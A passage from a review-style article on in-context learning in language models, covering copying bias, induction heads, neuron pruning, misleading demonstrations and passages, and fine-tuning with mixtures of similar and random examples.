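Three runs fit the pattern completely, two of them from the research institute Ai2. OLMo-7B-0424 is the clearest exception, because its accuracy rose before the requested value had lasting control. In the ten runs that stayed below chance, the requested value never gained lasting control. Lasting control is therefore a plausible precondition for success, but the runs also differed in data, size and length, so the comparison does not establish that it causes success.

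A model can learn the task without going through these stages in order. When the researchers trained Pythia-1.4B directly on similar prompts, its accuracy rose above chance after 10 or 20 steps, and the requested value began to determine its answer at about step 20. The long delay therefore seems to depend on learning from general text.

### Suppressing copying and teaching composition

If a model computes the right answer but copying overrides it, suppressing the copying should be enough to reveal that answer. Yang and colleagues tested this in SmolLM2-360M. They trained it further on ordinary text and, in the ten heads that most favoured the copied word, penalised attention from the answer position to the closest ending. In two runs, the heads' attention to that ending fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.01. P(copy) was still 0.56 and 0.57, and the model never wrote the correct word.

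Researchers found a similar result in Pythia-2.8B when they replaced the outputs of the 16 heads with the highest induction scores with outputs from other prompts. Given the start of the correct word, the model chose the right final ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. But when it had to write the whole word, its success rose only from 5% to 11%, and its accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt fell from 81% to 56%. The heads had made the model more likely to copy the ending, but they had also helped it with the parts of the task it could already do.

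Training on suitable documents worked much better. The researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B for another billion tokens and replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents. Each document defined a set of endings, showed some combinations and answered questions about others. The made-up words and endings were different from those in the test.

| Text used for continued training | P(copy) | Correct word written |
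|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| Ordinary text with passages that define a term and later use it | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| Ordinary text with 3% synthetic documents | 0.006 | 99.4% |

After training on 50 million tokens, only about 1.5 million of them from the synthetic documents, the model already wrote the correct word on 56% of prompts. Its predictions on ordinary text did not get measurably worse. Training on the passages with definitions did not produce the same gain.

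SmolLM2-360M also apparently learned to build new words for missing combinations without practising on such combinations. One set of synthetic training documents asked only for combinations that already appeared with another made-up word, so a model could answer every question by finding an example that matched both features and copying its endings. After this training, the models wrote missing combinations on 65% and 77% of test prompts in two runs, compared with 71% and 84% when the documents also asked for combinations they had not shown.

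The improvement was mostly limited to tasks like the one in the documents. SmolLM2-360M improved on the codes and the Quechua nouns, which have the same structure as the original task but use different symbols. Yang and colleagues also trained small sets of additional weights for five models with seven or eight billion weights. All five then wrote the missing word on at least 91% of prompts, but none improved reliably on other tests of composition, such as SCAN, where a model translates short commands into sequences of actions. OLMo-2-7B's score on SCAN fell by 17 to 22 percentage points.

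The researchers also used a language model to turn passages from real documents into a different kind of short exercise, such as one that swaps the names of three American states and then asks for the new name of California. After training on these, SmolLM2-1.7B was better at classifying texts when the prompt used made-up labels. It was 17.6 points more accurate on a set of questions and 17.2 points more accurate on encyclopedia entries than a model trained on the original documents. But P(copy) did not change on the made-up words. Using the labels a prompt assigns and combining its definitions were evidently separate skills for this model.

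### Removing neurons linked to copying

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) had more success with suppression by removing neurons, the individual units within a layer, from models with up to eight billion weights. One of their prompts pairs words with their number of vowels, "Dolphin" with 2 and "Beautiful" with 5, and then gives "Octopus". The correct answer is 3, so 2 or 5 would count as a copying error.

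They define a copying error as any wrong answer that matches a label in the prompt. The label can come from any example, not only the most similar one, so the definition includes blind copying and coincidences. In prompts with two examples, between 38% and 78% of the errors on this task were copying errors, depending on the model. The vowel counts in the dataset range from one to eight, and the correct count never appears in the prompt, so a random wrong guess would match one of the two labels 29% of the time (two in seven). Most models had a higher rate of copying errors than that, but some of those errors could still be guesses that happened to match.

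To find the neurons responsible, Ali and colleagues used a method called Integrated Gradients:

1. They raised a neuron's weights from zero to their trained values in 20 steps.
2. At each step, they measured how strongly a small change in the weights affected the gap between the probabilities of the copied answers and the correct one.
3. They added up these effects and averaged them over vowel-counting prompts to give the neuron a score.
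4. They set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons in one layer to zero.

They used 300 prompts to score the neurons, and another 100 to choose a layer and what share of its neurons to remove, from 1% to 10%. They then tested the resulting model on 18 other tasks without further adjustment. The tasks included changing letters to upper case, forming plurals, giving antonyms and naming the capital of a country. The table gives the average accuracy over the 18 tasks for the smallest version of GPT-2 and for OPT-2.7B, the largest model with results on every task.

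| Model | One example: before | One example: after | Four examples: before | Four examples: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27.1% | 35.1% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 39.2% | 44.1% | 68.6% | 70.8% |

With one example, GPT-2 changed a letter to upper case correctly 24% of the time. Removing the selected neurons raised this to 53%, while removing the same share of neurons at random raised it to 34%. The gains were smaller in Llama 3 8B, at most three points in each of six categories of ICLEval, the general test of in-context learning used in the experiments with false theories.

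Differences between the tasks may explain why removing neurons helped here, while penalising attention heads did not help SmolLM2. Even with all its neurons, GPT-2 was 96% accurate at changing letters to upper case if it saw two examples. It already had the ability, and with only one example it may have copied because it had not yet recognised the task. Removing neurons made no difference on tasks where it lacked the knowledge, and its accuracy with one example stayed at 11% for capital cities and 18% for the countries of landmarks. SmolLM2 likewise could not build the missing word, so the penalty could not make it answer correctly. The comparison is not exact because the two interventions changed different parts of different models.

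The name "copying neurons" may also be too broad. ICLEval includes tasks that require exact copying from the prompt, and the first version of Llama did better on these without its copying neurons. On tests of finding facts in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 scored 98.2% without these neurons and 98.4% with them. The neurons therefore do not seem essential for copying in general. They may contribute to premature answers when a model is unsure of the task.

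Side effects were mostly small, but Llama 3 8B became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose by 12%.

### Correct reviews that lower accuracy

Correct demonstrations can also mislead models on more ordinary tasks, such as classifying film reviews. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited sentences from SST-2 to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For example, they replaced "can" with "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and changed the label from positive to negative. The new label is correct, even though the sentence still contains the word "wonderful".

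Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations and an instruction to classify the sentiment. The queries were unedited reviews. As a control, the researchers replaced the demonstrations with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives the average accuracy over 100 random selections of demonstrations.

| Model | No demonstrations | Original reviews | All reviews edited | All neutral statements |
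|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

All six models were less accurate with correctly labelled, edited reviews than with no demonstrations, although the drop was tiny in the largest Qwen model. The neutral statements lowered accuracy much less, so the edited reviews did not do harm only by taking the place of useful examples. The instruction also makes it unlikely that the models misunderstood the task.

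Nearest-neighbour copying could explain the result. If a head matches reviews mainly by words such as "wonderful", a query that praises a film will resemble an edited review labelled "negative". The edited reviews had an average similarity to the originals of 0.92, on a scale where identical sentences score 1, and shared 87% of their words and punctuation marks. When a standard word-based search program chose the eight best demonstrations for a query, its choices from the edited and original sets overlapped by 93%, so a retrieval system of this kind would not filter out the edited reviews.

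Qiu and colleagues also tried a longer edit that resembled the original less closely. When only a few demonstrations were edited, it did less harm than the shorter edit, as one would expect if similarity matters. But these comparisons are all between an edited review and its original, and none measures which demonstration is closest to the query.

The researchers propose a different explanation, which they call contextual evidence shift. In their view, a model uses all the demonstrations together to work out what kind of inputs to expect and how to classify them. If many of the reviews use negation to reverse a positive word, the model may start to reverse ordinary reviews too. They describe the evidence in the prompt as a mixture,

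$$(1-m)\,\mathcal{P}_0 + m\,\mathcal{P}_1,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_0$ stands for ordinary reviews, $\mathcal{P}_1$ for edited ones, and $m$ is the total weight that the model gives to the edited demonstrations. If it weights them all equally, $m$ is simply the share of demonstrations that are edited. If it pays more attention to some positions or to closer matches, $m$ can be higher or lower.

Their results when only some of the demonstrations were edited help compare the two explanations. Suppose a model copies from only the nearest demonstration, and an edited review is as likely as an original one to be the nearest. Editing a quarter of the demonstrations should then cause about a quarter of the additional errors that editing all of them causes. The table compares these expected error rates with the measured ones.

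| Share of reviews edited | Llama 2 7B: expected | Llama 2 7B: measured | Llama 3.1 8B: expected | Llama 3.1 8B: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.8% | 1.5% | 9.3% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 21.6% | 5.0% | 17.6% | 3.4% |
| 75% | 32.3% | 19.7% | 25.8% | 9.1% |

Errors were much rarer than expected until most of the reviews were edited. This looks more like a vote among many demonstrations, or a rule inferred from all of them, than copying from one. But the model may still be copying from one review if its measure of similarity takes negation into account. An ordinary query may then match one of the remaining ordinary reviews, and match an edited one only when few ordinary ones are left. A more direct test would put one edited review among 31 ordinary ones and vary how closely the edited review resembles the query.

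If edited demonstrations shift the evidence, they should also help when the queries are edited in the same way. Llama 2 7B classified 93.6% of edited reviews correctly with no demonstrations, 48.0% with ordinary demonstrations and 88.7% with edited ones. Ordinary demonstrations, though correctly labelled, thus greatly reduced accuracy on queries containing a negation, and using edited ones avoided most of that loss. Most of the other models also improved when the demonstrations matched the queries. But accuracy fell from 46.1% to 28.8% in Gemma 4 2B and from 39.2% to 15.8% in Qwen3.5 2B, which the proposed explanation does not predict.

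Qiu and colleagues found similar but less consistent effects in reasoning tasks when they added irrelevant facts or numbers to the demonstrations without changing the answers. On complex arithmetic problems, adding this material to all the demonstrations lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 50.5% to 28.2% but did not lower the accuracy of the 13B and 70B versions. Label copying is unlikely to explain the drop, because each problem has its own numerical answer. The irrelevant material may instead have made it harder for the smaller model to learn the method from the demonstrations.

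### True passages that do not apply

A passage of text can mislead a model much as a correct demonstration can. Suppose a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, and the prompt contains a passage that correctly states the wage on 1 January 2016. The passage is closely related to the question, but its figure is the wrong answer.

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses 959 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model notices that closely related information does not answer the question. The misleading passage for each question is true but concerns a different time, a different place, or a different person or thing with the same name. The results do not directly measure nearest-neighbour copying, because these passages are not labelled examples.

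The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only on questions that each model answered correctly without a passage. After reading a true passage that did not apply to the question, the models switched to the answer it suggested 29.3% of the time on average. OLMo-2-13B switched 72.8% of the time, and the other five models switched between 16.4% and 26.1% of the time. A false passage that suggested the same answer misled the models more often, in 75.4% of cases.

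Adding a passage with the correct answer reduced how often the models chose the answer from the true but irrelevant passage to only 0.9%. They still chose the answer from the false passage 21.0% of the time, probably because it contradicted the correct one. A true passage about 2016 does not contradict one about 2015, so the model only has to pick the one that fits the question. In the made-up-word test, no example contains the correct combination, so the model has to build it.

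The models made some of these mistakes even when they could recognise the mismatch. On a sample of 200 questions, the researchers separately asked the models whether each passage applied to the question. In 62.4% of cases, the models recognised that the misleading true passages did not apply. In those cases, they still chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time when answering the question itself. Because the two tests used separate prompts, a model may have noticed the mismatch in one and missed it in the other.

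Telling the models to use only passages that applied, and otherwise to say they had insufficient information, reduced misleading answers from 29.3% to 15.1%. Correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined to answer 77.9% of the questions. Declining followed the instruction, since the prompt contained no applicable passage. But the instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the only passage was the correct one, so it made the models too cautious about information that did apply.

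## When no example resembles the query

When every demonstration is a poor match, a model should recognise this and answer in some way other than copying. A head that compares only the demonstrations cannot tell that even the best match is poor, because softmax weights depend on the gaps between scores, not on how high the scores are. The model also needs another source for its answer, such as knowledge stored in its weights, or it can only guess. If it has such a source but cannot recognise a poor match, it will copy a label even when it could have worked out the right one.

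Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*, studied how fine-tuning, or further training on one task, affects both abilities. They want a model that can use new examples, such as users' corrections to its translations, without more training. The model should use a correction that fits the current sentence and, when none fits, translate at least as well as if it had trained without examples in its prompts.

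### Fine-tuning with random or similar examples

The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) to translate from English into German, Hindi, Tamil or Lithuanian, using 50,000 sentence pairs for each language. They tested the models on both general text and text from specialised fields such as law and religion, giving 32 combinations of model, language and kind of text.

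In ordinary fine-tuning, the prompt contains only the sentence to translate. Two other methods put up to five translated examples before it, chosen at random in one and for their similarity to the sentence in the other. Malu and colleagues compared these three methods with a mixture of their own and with the original models.

The researchers tested each sentence with several sets of examples, ranging from random ones to sets that included a paraphrase of the sentence with its correct translation. They then grouped the results by how similar the closest example was to the sentence, splitting the 0 to 1 similarity scale at 0.33 and 0.67.

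| Examples during fine-tuning | Low similarity | Medium similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Better than the original model | Better than the original model | Worse than the original model in nearly all configurations |
| Random | Better than training on similar examples | Little benefit from the closer match | Worst of all |
| Similar | Worst of the fine-tuned models | Fairly good | Worse than the original model in nearly all configurations |
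| Mixture | Close to the best | Among the best | Among the best |

Many of the tests with high similarity should have been easy, because the label on the paraphrase was the correct translation and the model only had to copy it. Training with random examples made the models worse at this than training with no examples.

More surprisingly, training on similar examples also made the models worse at using very close ones, probably because the closest sentences in the training data were seldom near-duplicates. When the researchers added a paraphrase of every training sentence to the collection, models trained on similar examples did well at high similarity, but their accuracy at low similarity fell sharply.

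Two other tasks gave broadly similar results. In the first, models turned questions into SQL database queries and were tested on eleven databases. Training with random examples was again worse than training with none when the test prompt contained a close match. But training on similar examples did no harm when the examples in the test prompt were unlike the query. The collection of labelled questions was small, so even the most similar examples were often not very similar, and the training prompts were close to random ones.

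The second task was semantic parsing, which here meant turning requests in Spanish, German and French into structured commands. Models trained on similar examples did worse when similarity to the query was low or medium, and those trained on random examples did worse when it was high.

In an artificial task where the models turned one sequence of letters into another, training on similar examples even did best at low and medium similarity. The mixture came second at those levels and did best at high similarity. The harm from similar examples therefore depends on the task and on how similar the training examples really are.

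### Why each method teaches only part of the task

Malu and colleagues explain these results with a small transformer that can choose between copying and answering from its weights. Let $\hat f$ be the answer stored in the weights and $\bar y$ the plain average of all the labels in the prompt. The output is

$$\hat y = w_0 \hat f + \sum_i w_i y_i + w_{\text{avg}}\,\bar y,$$

where the weights come from a softmax over these scores:

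- 0 for the stored answer
- $\beta m_i + b$ for example $i$, which has similarity $m_i$ to the query
- $\gamma \sum_j m_j + b$ for the plain average

The stored answer works like a "no match" item that supplies an answer instead of a zero. Since its score is fixed, an example outscores it only if

$$m_i > -\frac{b}{\beta}.$$

With β = 20 and b = −10, for instance, the example needs a similarity above 0.5.

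The table compares different settings on two prompts, each with four examples. The similarities are 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 in the first prompt, and 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 in the second. The values of β and b are illustrative but follow the directions in the researchers' analysis, and γ is zero throughout.

| Training prompts | β | b | No close match: weight on the stored answer | One close match: weight on its label |
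|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0 | −10 | near 1 | near 0 |
| Similar examples | 0 | 10 | near 0 | 0.25 |
| One close example in every prompt | 100 | 0 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Random examples in some prompts, one close example in others | 20 | −10 | near 1 | near 1 |

If all the training examples are random, their labels don't help, and the model can reduce its loss by lowering b until it ignores them. It then also ignores a near-duplicate of the query. If all the examples are similar to the query, any of their labels is a good enough prediction, so the model can learn blind copying, in which it raises b and averages the labels regardless of whether the examples resemble the query.

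The third row shows nearest-neighbour copying. It works well when there is a close match, but in the first prompt it gives 71% of the weight to an example with a similarity of 0.12, whose label is no more useful than the others. Only the model in the last row handles both prompts correctly, because its training included prompts with and without a close match.

The model also explains why training on similar examples leaves the stored answer weak. If $y$ is the true answer and the loss is $(\hat y - y)^2$, the slope of the loss with respect to the stored answer is

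$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat f} = 2w_0(\hat y - y).$$

As the model learns to rely on the examples, $w_0$ approaches zero and so does this slope. At $w_0 = 0.001$, the stored answer gets a thousandth of the correction it would get for the same error at $w_0 = 1$, so training barely improves the answer the model will need when no example fits.

Malu and colleagues prove that the slopes are zero at the limits of these settings, and that each limit is the best one for its own training prompts. They assume that the stored answer is more accurate than a random example's label but less accurate than a close example's label. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches these limits, and their model, with its three adjustable scores, is far simpler than a language model.

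### Testing for copying

Accuracy alone does not show how a fine-tuned model reached its answer, so the researchers also designed three probes:

- **In-weights score.** The model translates a sentence once with random examples and once with none. The score is the similarity between the two translations.
- **In-context score.** The prompt contains a paraphrase of the sentence with the correct translation, along with random examples. The score is the average similarity between the model's answer and each label in the prompt, with more weight on labels whose inputs resemble the query.
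- **Copy score.** The prompt contains the same material, but the researchers shuffle the labels so that none belongs to its input. The score is the answer's greatest similarity to any label except the one now attached to the paraphrase.

A high in-weights score shows that random examples hardly affect the answer, but the answer could be equally bad both times. A high in-context score does not prove that the model used the paraphrase, because a good translation from memory would also resemble the correct label.

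To see how the copy score works, suppose the model has to translate "The shop is closed today" into German, and the shuffled prompt contains these pairs:

| English sentence | German label attached to it | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| She plays the piano. | Das Geschäft ist heute geschlossen. | The shop is closed today. |
| Today the shop is closed. | Der Fluss ist tief. | The river is deep. |
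| The river is deep. | Sie spielt Klavier. | She plays the piano. |

A model that copies from the nearest example answers "Der Fluss ist tief", the label on the paraphrase. The copy score excludes that label, so this model scores low even though it has copied a wrong answer word for word, while a model that answers "Sie spielt Klavier" scores high. The probe therefore measures blind copying rather than nearest-neighbour copying. It is also an artificial stress test, since real prompts seldom pair a near-duplicate of the query with the translation of an unrelated sentence.

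Another weakness of the probe is that one of the labels it counts is the correct translation. A model can therefore get a high copy score by ignoring the examples and translating "Das Geschäft ist heute geschlossen" from memory, or by searching the labels for a good translation of the query, regardless of which sentence that label follows. Singh and colleagues found a strategy like the second, which isn't blind copying, in a small transformer. Leaving the correct translation out of the shuffled prompt would remove the ambiguity.

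With random training examples, the in-weights score rose during training while the in-context score fell steadily. With similar examples, the in-context score held steady or rose, but the in-weights score was clearly lower than with the other methods. The mixture kept the in-context score up and raised the in-weights score almost as much as random examples did.

The copy score fell during training with random examples and with the mixture, but was higher with similar examples. Translating from memory is unlikely to explain this difference, because the models with the highest in-weights scores had lower copy scores. But the models could be searching the labels for the correct translation, so the probe is weaker evidence of blind copying than its name suggests. Malu and colleagues caution that training on similar examples may not consistently increase copying on real data, since some sentences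 have no close neighbours.

### Training on a mixture

The proposed mixture, Contrastive-Context, combines three kinds of training prompt. A share $1-p$ of the prompts contains only random examples. Half of the rest contain only similar examples, and the other half contain one similar example among random ones. A further share of prompts, ε, also contains a near-duplicate of the query, which another language model writes.

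For translation, the near-duplicate is a paraphrase that can have the same translation. For database queries, the paraphrase also changes a detail. For example, "Is molecule TR183 known to be a carcinogen?" becomes "Molecule KAC16 is carcinogenic. Yes or No?", and its answer is a query that looks up KAC16. The model has to replace KAC16 with TR183, so the task rewards adapting a close example instead of copying it exactly.

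At every level of similarity, the mixture gave the best accuracy on database queries and was competitive or better in semantic parsing. The gains did not depend much on which of three language models wrote the paraphrases, or on the exact proportions as long as $p$ and ε were between 0.1 and 0.5.

Removing near-duplicates from the mixture lowered accuracy at high similarity, and removing similar examples drawn from the training data lowered it at medium similarity. The models evidently needed practice at each level, and practice with near-duplicates did not fully prepare them for moderately close matches.

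The evidence for putting one similar example among random ones is weaker. A simpler mixture, in which the examples in a prompt were either all random or all similar, did as well as the full mixture at low and medium similarity. It did worse at high similarity, but it also lacked the full mixture's near-duplicates. When the researchers removed those from the full mixture, the two methods were equivalent.

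In theory, the simpler mixture could teach a model to average all the labels in the prompt whenever the examples' total similarity to the query is high. This would fail if only one example fitted the query. But the setting in the last row of the earlier table also works for this mixture, so the failure is possible but not inevitable. Malu and colleagues suggest that the similar examples differed enough to teach the model to compare them.

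### When the correct answer is not in the prompt

Copying cannot work when the correct label is missing from the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations give the occupations of several people, none of them a researcher, and the query is "Geoffrey Hinton". A model that can only copy labels would score zero on a test made up of such prompts.

Language models can answer some queries correctly even when no demonstration has the query's label. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on classifying questions into six categories, after fine-tuning it on the same dataset. Each test prompt contained four demonstrations, none with the query's label. The model still reached considerable accuracy while its induction heads were almost fully suppressed. This rules out simple copying as the explanation, but the model could have learned the six categories during fine-tuning,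 so the test does not show how much the demonstrations helped.

*Beyond the Induction Circuit* (Zhao and Inoue, 2025) proposes that the model uses the demonstrations to identify which attribute of the query to report. For example, the model's representation of Geoffrey Hinton may include his occupation, nationality and field of study. If the demonstrations are about occupations, the model reads his occupation from that representation. The fact that he is a researcher has to come from the model's weights. The function vectors described earlier could play a similar role to the demonstrations, since they represent a task without containing the answer to a particular query.

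Zhao and Inoue tested the idea in small transformers trained on artificial data. Each input was a vector that combined 16 attributes, each with 16 possible values. In each prompt, the labels gave the demonstrations' values for one attribute, and the model had to give the query's value for that attribute. Each group of four attributes shared its own set of 16 labels, so there were 64 labels in all. The standard prompt had four demonstrations.

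Even a transformer with one layer and one head did much better with demonstrations than without them. A network with two layers and eight heads did better still, after a sudden improvement during training. Adding more heads to the single layer, or adding a second layer with one head, made little difference.

The researchers did not restrict the tests to prompts without the correct label, because training on such prompts alone could teach a model to avoid every label it saw. Some successes could therefore have come from copying. With $k$ demonstrations, the chance that the correct label appears is

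$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^k,$$

which is 6% for one demonstration, 23% for four and 54% for twelve. If copying produced most of the correct answers, accuracy should have risen steeply with the number of demonstrations. It hardly rose after the first one, which fits the idea that a single demonstration is nearly enough to identify the attribute.

The networks seemed to work in two stages, the first of which was to find the right group of labels. When the researchers replaced all the inputs with zeros, the model still favoured the correct group of 16 based on the labels in the prompt. Without demonstrations, it could not identify the group.

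The second stage was to choose a label within the group. The larger network attended mainly to the demonstrations' inputs before its sudden improvement, and mainly to their labels afterwards. Zhao and Inoue call this generalised induction, because the attention resembles that of an induction head even though the correct label is not there to copy. But they show it for an individual prompt, and do not explain how the network turns the labels it reads into one that is not among them.

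The networks also depended heavily on what they had learned in training. When Zhao and Inoue generated new values for the attributes, accuracy fell almost to chance. The network could use demonstrations to select an attribute it already represented, but not to learn a new one. Min and colleagues suggest that language models may likewise fail in context on a task if they have not already learned how its inputs relate to its labels.

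*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that when language models could recognise the task but no demonstration resembled the query, one demonstration was significantly better than none. Adding more only made the models more confident about which task they were doing. We would expect this if dissimilar examples identify the task and the answer comes from the model's weights.

### Irrelevant examples in current models

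An unrelated example can therefore help, but it can also distract. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open-weight models three examples with full, correct solutions, chosen at random from the same task as the query.

| Task | Qwen3 8B: none | Qwen3 8B: three | Gemma 4 E4B: none | Gemma 4 E4B: three | Ministral 3 8B: none | Ministral 3 8B: three |
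|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 83.2% | 79.8% | 67.7% | 77.9% | 87.5% | 68.1% |
| Finding the name between two others in a list | 31.3% | 46.1% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 62.0% | 49.5% |
| Questions that need several documents | 38.0% | 37.6% | 33.8% | 32.6% | 23.1% | 27.1% |
| Following unusual instructions | 32.4% | 30.5% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 28.5% | 26.5% |

The same kind of example lowered Ministral's mathematics score by 19 points and raised Gemma's by 10. Gemma may have gained mostly because solved examples show the required answer format, which would help it more than a model that already follows that format. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the format, and it scored about 91% without examples when another language model extracted its answers.

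Ministral sometimes solved one of the example problems instead of the query. Zhang and colleagues measured how often its wrong answers matched the answer to an example. They also tried examples that a retrieval system had chosen for their similarity to the query, from problems the model had solved on some attempts but not others. These examples had much longer solutions.

| Examples | Average prompt length | Correct answers | Wrong answers that match an example |
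|---|---|---|---|
| Three random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One similar | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three similar | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

About half of the errors in the first two rows matched an example's answer, as did 87% of those in the last. With random examples, the model was therefore repeating answers from problems that didn't particularly resemble the query. Some matches could be coincidences, but coincidence is unlikely to explain the rise from 15% to 64%.

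Accuracy dropped with three similar examples and recovered with only one, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the length of the prompt. But cutting the examples from three to one also reduced the number of answers the model could copy.

A separate experiment tested the effect of length more directly. The researchers paraphrased each mathematics problem so that it used the same method but had a different final answer. Giving the model this paraphrase and its solution worked much better than giving it no example or an unrelated one. Because the answers differed, copying the final answer would not have helped. Repeating the example improved accuracy further at first, but after enough repetitions accuracy fell below the level without examples, so a long prompt can do harm even when everything in it is relevant.

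How a prompt presents irrelevant material also affects accuracy. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated passages of text to the prompts of models that answer questions about images. The passages generally lowered accuracy, and they did more harm when the prompt introduced them as possibly related to the image. The passages were not solved examples, but including a set of demonstrations also implies that it is relevant, since people normally choose examples they expect to help.
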